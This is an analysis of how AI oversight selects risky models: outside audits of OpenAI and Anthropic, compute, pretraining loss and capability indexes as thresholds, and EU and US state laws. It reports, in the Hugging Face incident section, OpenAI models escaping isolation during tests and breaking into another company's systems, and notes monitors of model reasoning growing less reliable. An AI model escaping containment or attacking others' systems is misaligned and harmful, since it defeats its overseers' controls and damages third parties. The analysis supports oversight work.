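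Transluce's staff will study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but the public will see only the findings on released models. This is a serious restriction because internal models are often the most capable. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will get the full findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also has to approve the staff who take part, and decides whether to grant their requests for anything extra. But Transluce takes no payment for the pilot beyond the cost of computation, equipment and office space, and it expects to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

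NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but agrees that it doesn't keep Altman's promise. He regards Goodfire's part as closer to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work could still make the models safer, but it is a weak form of outside checking.

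### What METR could confirm

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report are the best evidence so far of what outside checking can achieve. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October, before the new access began, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

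Anthropic had concluded in a report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

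So the evidence supported the conclusion about July's models, but not the idea that the same methods would work for later ones. Someone who read only the public report could easily have missed the difference.

The next reviews drew on much more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic's report had said they had not. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence but interpreted the threshold differently. More access alone won't settle such a disagreement, because the threshold's wording allows both interpretations.

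In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

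Anthropic's concern is reasonable, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

In September, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra, who works with METR, thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra considers fairly transparent, didn't include the prompts or code.

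If the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could at least check how the first interpreted it. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

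## Could pretraining loss, effective compute or a capability index do better?

Training compute is easy to count but less informative to regulators each year, while capability tests come late and are hard to compare. Several measures fall between the two. Effective compute adjusts the compute count for better training methods, pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, and a capability index combines many benchmark results into one score. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about loss, and both companies published figures that developers normally keep secret.

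### Effective compute

A model's effective compute is the amount of training compute that an older reference method would have needed to reach the same performance:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

If a developer's new training run uses twice as much compute as its last one, and its algorithms are three times as efficient, its effective compute is six times as high, while plain compute only doubles. Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better proxy for risk than plain compute, but they consider it much harder to measure.

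Effective compute depends on the reference task, because a new method rarely helps equally with everything. Suppose a method makes training three times as efficient for predicting text, ten times for programming, and no more efficient for biology. A run that uses it with twice the compute of an older run has 6 times the older run's effective compute for text, 20 times for programming and twice for biology. Anthropic's former policy required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so this run would have needed one if the company had used text or programming as the reference task, but not if it had used biology.

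OpenAI's models show the same problem. Measured by loss, o1 had hardly any more effective compute than GPT-4o, but measured by benchmark scores it had more than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had better pretraining.

Outsiders also have to guess the size of the gain. Small differences between the usual estimates of algorithmic progress compound, so over three years the estimated gain ranges from about 23-fold to 64-fold. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would have between 7 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute by the standards of late 2023, so it could fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order. A developer can measure the gain better with its own experiments, but hardly anyone would repeat a large run with outdated methods just to measure it.

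Effective compute is therefore most useful inside a company that compares each model with its predecessor on the same tasks. It would make a poor legal threshold, since a developer could pick whichever reference task gave the lowest figure. Rough estimates of it can still help a regulator decide when a raw compute threshold is out of date. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 10^26 threshold has to fall to 10^25 after about two years to keep covering the same level of performance.

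### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave each correct next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 50%, "like" 25% and "chocolate" 80%, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the cross-entropy loss, is 0.77.

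Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15. The model's average uncertainty equals that of an even choice among 2.15 tokens. OpenAI publishes "log-perplexity", another name for the loss. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.47, and a loss of 0.76 to one of 2.14.

Raschka points out that this measures prediction, not success at tasks, but is fascinated by how well it correlates with perceived performance in practice.

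### Pachocki's case for shared limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure for the whole industry in November. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern AI's intelligence comes mostly from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the many other techniques mostly make use of it. If that is right, loss tracks the main source of general ability. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute count would miss.

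OpenAI's "Perplexity and Intelligence" post gives losses for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. According to a short summary, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the losses are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

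*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), helps explain why the limit might use loss. It calls monitoring written reasoning OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave in new situations, and reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. Writing out reasoning doesn't lower a model's loss, so loss is a rough measure of what the model can do without it. If monitors can catch a plan that a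 model works out in writing, it makes sense to limit what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests. This should affect loss less than scores on ordinary capability tests, because a raw pretrained model only predicts text, and nothing in that task would lead it to underperform.

### How fast is loss falling?

OpenAI published losses for 13 models, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and Radar Digital reports that METR puts it between four and ten.

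A developer at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but would need almost three years at the old one.

The size of the change is open to doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

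A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could also have distorted the trend. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer that has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its figures understate the progress between those two models, and the trend before 2026 looks flatter than it was.

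Even if the fall is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw isn't certain of this explanation, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. It is at least as plausible as research suddenly becoming seven times faster. If it is right, the steep part of the line mixes two years of delayed progress with new progress, and anyone who extrapolates from that part will expect the next limit too soon.

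Capability scores didn't accelerate as much as loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis METR published on 5 December, that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A loss test scores each prediction separately, whereas a benchmark usually lets the model reason at length before answering. A model could therefore improve much more at prediction than at using a long answer, or the reverse. The hypothesis appears in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

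The figures are good enough to serve as a warning, so a company whose loss suddenly falls much faster than before should run its capability tests earlier than planned. The figures are much weaker support for stopping at a particular number such as 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Kaplan's reply

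Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's internal index, o3 scores 149 and GPT-4o scores 127, although their losses are almost the same. Radar Digital cautions that Anthropic obtained its scores with differing test setups, but the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a similar result. In the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 128.3 and o3 scores 146.8. That gap is 18.5 points, compared with 22 on Anthropic's index, and the uncertainty ranges don't come close to overlapping.

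The objection is stronger over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Between those releases, the ECI score rose from 125.8 to 152.0. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop a little below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI might have made nearly all of that progress without reaching the limit.

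Kaplan also argues that developers can manipulate the number. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, they could do so by changing how they organise training or format the evaluation. For example, a developer could hold back much of its code until after pretraining, so that the raw model predicts code badly. It could also make the model less confident. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of 80%, its loss is 0.22. Lowering the probability to 60% raises the loss to 0.51, but the model still ranks the same token first.

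People who agree that a limit on loss is incomplete disagree about how serious the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could surely raise perplexity easily while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game, although deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be trivial. An auditor could undo a simple change in the model's confidence before scoring it, but would need the training records to find out that a developer had moved its code to a later stage of training.

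The remaining objection concerns incentives. A cap on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic also warns, according to Lorica, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that algorithmic progress would accumulate during the pause, which could end abruptly if China stole the new methods. He would rather cap compute or delay deployment. Accumulated progress would be just as much of a problem under a limit on capability scores, so that point doesn't favour Anthropic's approach over OpenAI's.

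Some of the criticism applies to a stricter proposal than Pachocki's. The words "and other measurements" leave room for a limit that also covers post-training, and OpenAI staff said they weren't making a specific proposal yet. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover much of what loss misses, but evasion and research speed are much harder to measure than loss, and oaoage reports that Anthropic itself describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

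### Why OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses aren't comparable

Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

The units differ because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other's splits it into 250, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct. They are right, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.20 for both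 models.

Differences in test data are a harder problem. Some code is repetitive and easy to predict, and a model has a lower loss on code that resembles its training data. A model with a loss of 0.80 on one company's code could therefore be weaker than a model with a loss of 0.90 on another's. The companies are unlikely to exchange their private code, and a public sample would soon end up in training data.

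An outside evaluator could make the figures comparable by running every company's base models on the same secret test set, but someone would still have to choose the text. Results on software would reveal little about virology, and if the test set covered every subject, an improvement in one dangerous subject might barely change the overall figure.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A capability index measures the finished model, so it includes the effects of reinforcement learning. The ECI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The basic formula is:

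expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27%, and one with a capability of 150 about 73%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, they should score about 73% and 95%. Software works backwards from the published scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

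This allows Epoch AI to compare models that were never evaluated on the same benchmark, as long as overlapping results from other models link the benchmarks. An old model may have results only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard benchmarks, but models from the years between were evaluated on some of both. The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

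An index can catch models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold for the EU's presumption, while Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.3 and Llama at 127.7 on its index, so an index threshold of 135 would select R1 and leave out Llama.

However, scores near a threshold would cause disputes. GPT-5.1 scores 150.3, with a range of 148.8 to 152.0, so a regulator couldn't be confident whether a rule that applied at 150 covered the model. The score would also depend on the test setup, and a developer trying to stay below the threshold would have a reason to use a weak one.

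### What one general score hides

A single score can hide large differences between abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress and finds no acceleration in one, which is based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

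A trend in the best scores can also hide differences between companies. The acceleration in 2024, nostalgebraist found, came from OpenAI's models alone.

A bigger problem for regulators is that a general index can miss specific dangers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 139.6 on the ECI, about seven points below o3. But after OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology, it did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. The ECI score is for the release version, though the biology version would probably have scored about the same. A company deciding whether a model needs safeguards against biological misuse would learn much more from the SecureBio result.

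### Which measure suits which decision?

| Measure | When it is available | Cost | Comparison between companies | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain compute | Before training | Very low | Good, with shared counting rules | Scale of training only |
| Effective compute | Rough estimate before training | Low if the developer already runs the experiments | Poor without a shared reference task | Adds better methods, for the chosen task |
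| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured during it | Very low | Poor without shared data and units | General predictive ability before post-training |
| Capability index | After post-training | Low to moderate | Fairly good with the same tests and setup | General ability of the finished model |
| Direct evaluation | Best after post-training | Low to very high | Often poor | Specific dangers and help to users |

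Measuring loss takes little compute because the model only has to process the test text. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, 10 million tokens take about 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP, or 27 minutes on one Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A developer could measure loss every day during pretraining for less than the cost of one serious biology exercise.

Plain compute is still the most practical of the five for a legal rule that has to apply before training. Loss could serve as an alarm during training, with each company's models compared only against its own past models. An index is better suited to a second check after post-training. Running a few cheap benchmarks on models below the compute threshold could identify another model like R1.

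That check would also help with distillation, which both compute and pretraining loss can miss. If a small model learns from a much larger teacher during post-training, the official count excludes the teacher's compute and the student's pretraining loss doesn't change, but the student's benchmark scores would probably rise. They might not rise much if the teacher taught it only virology, so a regulator would still need a virology test for that danger.

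## How do laws and company policies combine the two measures?

The EU selects models by compute and then uses their capability results to decide which safeguards they need. California's law sets a compute threshold and lets companies set their own capability thresholds. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and California's law did not cover the incident.

### The two-step design

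Heim and Koessler favour using compute only as a first filter because it is a crude proxy for risk. They add that a threshold should be higher if the requirements attached to it are stricter. Koessler and colleagues agree that compute should only prompt further scrutiny, but they would let a capability threshold trigger responses as drastic as pausing development.

Heim and Koessler argue that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A small model can infringe copyright or discriminate against job applicants as easily as a large one, so rules against such harms should apply to models of any size.

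Rules that use a compute threshold depend on three premises: nearly all models capable of large-scale harm are above the threshold, scrutiny places little burden on the harmless models above it, and the tests find dangerous abilities. A failure of the first premise is the hardest to notice, because nobody examines the models that the threshold exempts.

Suppose 90% of dangerous models are above the threshold and the tests detect 80% of those. The threshold and tests together then catch 72% of all dangerous models. If only 60% are above the threshold, they catch 48%, and even perfect tests would catch only 60%. A regulator in that position would gain more from a better way of choosing which models to test than from improving the tests.

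Heim and Koessler anticipated some of this. They suggested adding capability evaluations to the compute threshold to make sure the rules covered the most capable models, and expected other laws to deal with some dangerous small ones. But they would not use evaluations as the first filter, because the results come too late.

### The European Union

The AI Act follows the two-step design most closely. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

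The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

- the model's size, training data and training compute
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and its number of registered end users

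So the Commission could designate a model partly because it is popular. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The developer of a designated model has the same duties as the developer of one above the threshold, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The EU's Code of Practice sets out much of the second step. Signatories define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and plan safeguards for each tier. They also choose points during development for lighter tests, and the Code suggests training compute as one way to define those points.

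The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or the Annex XIII criteria, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Act lists algorithmic improvements as one reason to change the threshold, so the Commission could respond to more efficient training without waiting for a new law.

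### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 gives regulators no comparable flexibility. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

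Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds they use. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their frontier models internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

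A large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the state can enforce a capability threshold that the company wrote.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025), to satisfy opponents, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. An earlier Assembly analysis describes committee amendments to the July 2025 version that would have made developers disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds.

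The California legislature knew that SB 53's compute threshold might not be enough. In one of the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require new legislation.

The Department of Technology must now recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the Legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how easily they can do so, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does better than a capability test on all three criteria, so they favour a new compute figure over a capability trigger. The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. Congress has not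 adopted one, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in November.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Ziosi and colleagues say SB 53 inspired both. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

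### Company policies

Companies already know which of their models are new and powerful, so they have less need for a filter and base their policies almost directly on capability. OpenAI's framework applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds, including an unexpectedly strong distilled model. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

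Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its Frontier Safety Framework also includes an earlier alert level to give the company time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly stopped using compute to decide when to test. In its first framework, from 2024, DeepMind aimed to run new tests each time effective compute rose sixfold. Its 2025 framework relies mainly on regular testing and on events such as a new frontier model.

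The companies can change these thresholds themselves. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 restrains such changes only mildly, by requiring a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Two invented models

Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue has two models. One is a general assistant that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has no especially dangerous ability. The other is a smaller model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and is very good at breaking into computers.

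| Rules | General assistant (6 × 10^25) | Hacking model (8 × 10^24) | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts this | Ordinary duties only, unless the Commission designates it | The Commission, if Parliament and the Council don't object |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | The Legislature |
| OpenAI's framework | Tests, but probably no extra safeguards | Tests, then safeguards if it reaches "High" | OpenAI |

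The hacking model is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would bring it to the threshold, and with the permitted 30% error, its true total might already be slightly above it. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer's main duties concern documentation and copyright.

Strictly, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class regardless of its compute. But a model that excels only at hacking may not count as equal to the most advanced models, so the Commission would probably have to designate it, and would first have to learn of its hacking ability. The developer has no routine duty to send the Commission test results for such a model, so the evidence might have to come from outside researchers or a victim.

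California's law covers neither model, even if the developer also has a third model above 10^26 FLOP. The company would then be a large frontier developer, but its framework and reports would have to cover only the third model. The general assistant would become a frontier model only if the developer trained it with more than 4 × 10^25 additional FLOP, two-thirds of the original amount. The New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to California's that they probably wouldn't cover either model.

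OpenAI's framework gives nearly the opposite result to the EU's compute threshold. The larger model has few restrictions, and the smaller hacking model may need strong safeguards. That fits the danger better, but OpenAI alone decides whether the hacking model has reached "High".

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI says it had reduced the models' safeguards so that the tests would show their full hacking ability.

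This complicates the two-step design, which uses capability tests to discover danger, because here the test itself caused the harm. A rule that requires good tests before release wouldn't necessarily make those tests safe to run.

SB 53 was already in force, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). At least two parts of the law could have excluded the incident.

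The first is the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the reliance on 10^26 operations, which implies that the models involved used less. If so, they weren't frontier models under the law, and its duties didn't apply to them. But McCandlish works for a competitor that wants a lower threshold, and outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's compute figures.

The second is the definition of a reportable incident, which would have been an obstacle at any level of compute. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

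- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A break-in at a platform for sharing AI models is unlikely to kill or injure anyone or cause $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is the closest match, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its tests to elicit hacking, not an escape, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies. They could also dispute whether getting past technical barriers counts as deceiving the developer.

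Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore probably not have made OpenAI report the incident. But if the models were between the two thresholds, the lower one would have required OpenAI's published framework to cover the risks of using them internally, and the state would have received summaries of those risks. That might have led to better isolation before the tests, or at least given officials some idea that such tests were happening.

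Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the governor should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. Its advantage was a broader definition of a safety incident, which included any critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. From 2027, a state agency could also have changed the compute threshold without going back to the Legislature. However, SB 1047 also started from 10^26 operations, so at first it might have missed the same models.

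The EU's Code of Practice fits the incident better because signatories are expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, normally within five days. However, it is uncertain whether this duty covers a model that the developer hasn't yet put on the EU market.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

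### California's review

In September, California's governor ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols, and people who had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI. Four outside experts advised the Government Operations Agency on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the agency published on 18 November.

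This review is separate from the Department of Technology's annual report on the definitions. The summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold. Most of the recommendations it lists concern other gaps. The state would expand incident reporting, which would address the narrow definition of an incident. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which would cover models before release. They would also need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

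One recommendation does affect which companies the law covers. It would have the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would apply those standards regardless of compute, including to companies with small, harmless models. A simple baseline, such as isolating a model properly during hacking tests, might be reasonable for everyone, but independent testing of every model would be far too expensive.

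Legislators then introduced two bills on 7 December. AB 1 would keep SB 53's compute threshold but lower it from 10^26 to 10^25, and SB 27 would restrict the largest developers' AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says the bills implement the review's recommendations and in some places go further. The sponsors evidently think 10^26 is too high, whether or not that view appears in the review.

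### Four ways to close the gap

Legislators could lower the compute threshold, add a capability trigger, let a regulator designate models, or cover everything a large developer builds. The table applies each remedy to the two invented models and to a third case, in which a small company makes the hacking model.

| Remedy | General assistant | Large developer's hacking model | Small developer's hacking model | Earliest effect |
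|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 | Covered | Missed | Missed | Before training |
| Hacking score as a second trigger | Missed, unless compute covers it | Covered if tests find the ability | Covered if somebody tests it | After early tests |
| Designation by a regulator | Possible | Possible | Possible | When the regulator has evidence |
| Coverage of large developers | Covered | Covered | Missed | Before training |

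Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, and it keeps the early warning and legal certainty of a compute figure, but it may cover too much. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition puts unnecessary rules on fairly benign models. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's clear, narrow scope but accepts that its definition of a frontier model could be better. AB 1's extra costs would depend partly on whether it keeps the revenue condition for the heaviest duties, as in the dispute over Anthropic's proposal.

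The remedy also becomes less effective over time. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a developer could match the general assistant's performance by late 2028 with about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below AB 1's threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold or let someone else do so.

A capability trigger depends on what the model can do. In the example with percentages, a cheap check that found half of the dangerous models below the compute threshold would raise the share of dangerous models that reach full tests from 60% to 80%, and the share caught from 48% to 64%. The federal government's classified cyber benchmark does a similar job for its voluntary access scheme. But developers would have to test models that the law doesn't otherwise cover, and they would have an incentive not to try very hard.

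Designation handles unforeseen cases better, because the regulator can weigh several kinds of evidence without waiting for a single score to cross a limit. But it requires a regulator with enough staff and technical knowledge to find the right models, and developers can't be sure in advance whether it will apply to them. The power that legislators removed from SB 53 was more limited than the EU's. It would have let the Attorney General change the general definition of a covered developer, but the Assembly's description doesn't mention a power to designate individual models.

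Rules that cover a whole developer would do the most to address incidents like the one at Hugging Face. An internal test can be dangerous whether the model is above or below a compute threshold, and a company's isolation and monitoring protect against all of its models. SB 27 defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that meets the spending test would need only one such model to be covered, so a small error in counting another model's compute would rarely matter.

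SB 27 would use this definition to slow research rather than to require evaluations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the share of compute such a company can spend on frontier research, starting in April 2027. It would also make the company wait before using a new frontier model to automate that research. The same definition could support safety duties for all of a company's models, though a sensible law would exempt trivial ones, such as a spam filter. The draft of SB 53 seems to have been a step in this direction, because it covered foundation models below the compute threshold until legislators excluded them.

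None of this helps if the hacking model comes from a company that spends $50 million a year on research. To reach that company, a regulator would need a capability trigger or the power to designate the model, and California has neither. The EU can designate the model, but somebody has to tell the Commission about the model's hacking ability first.
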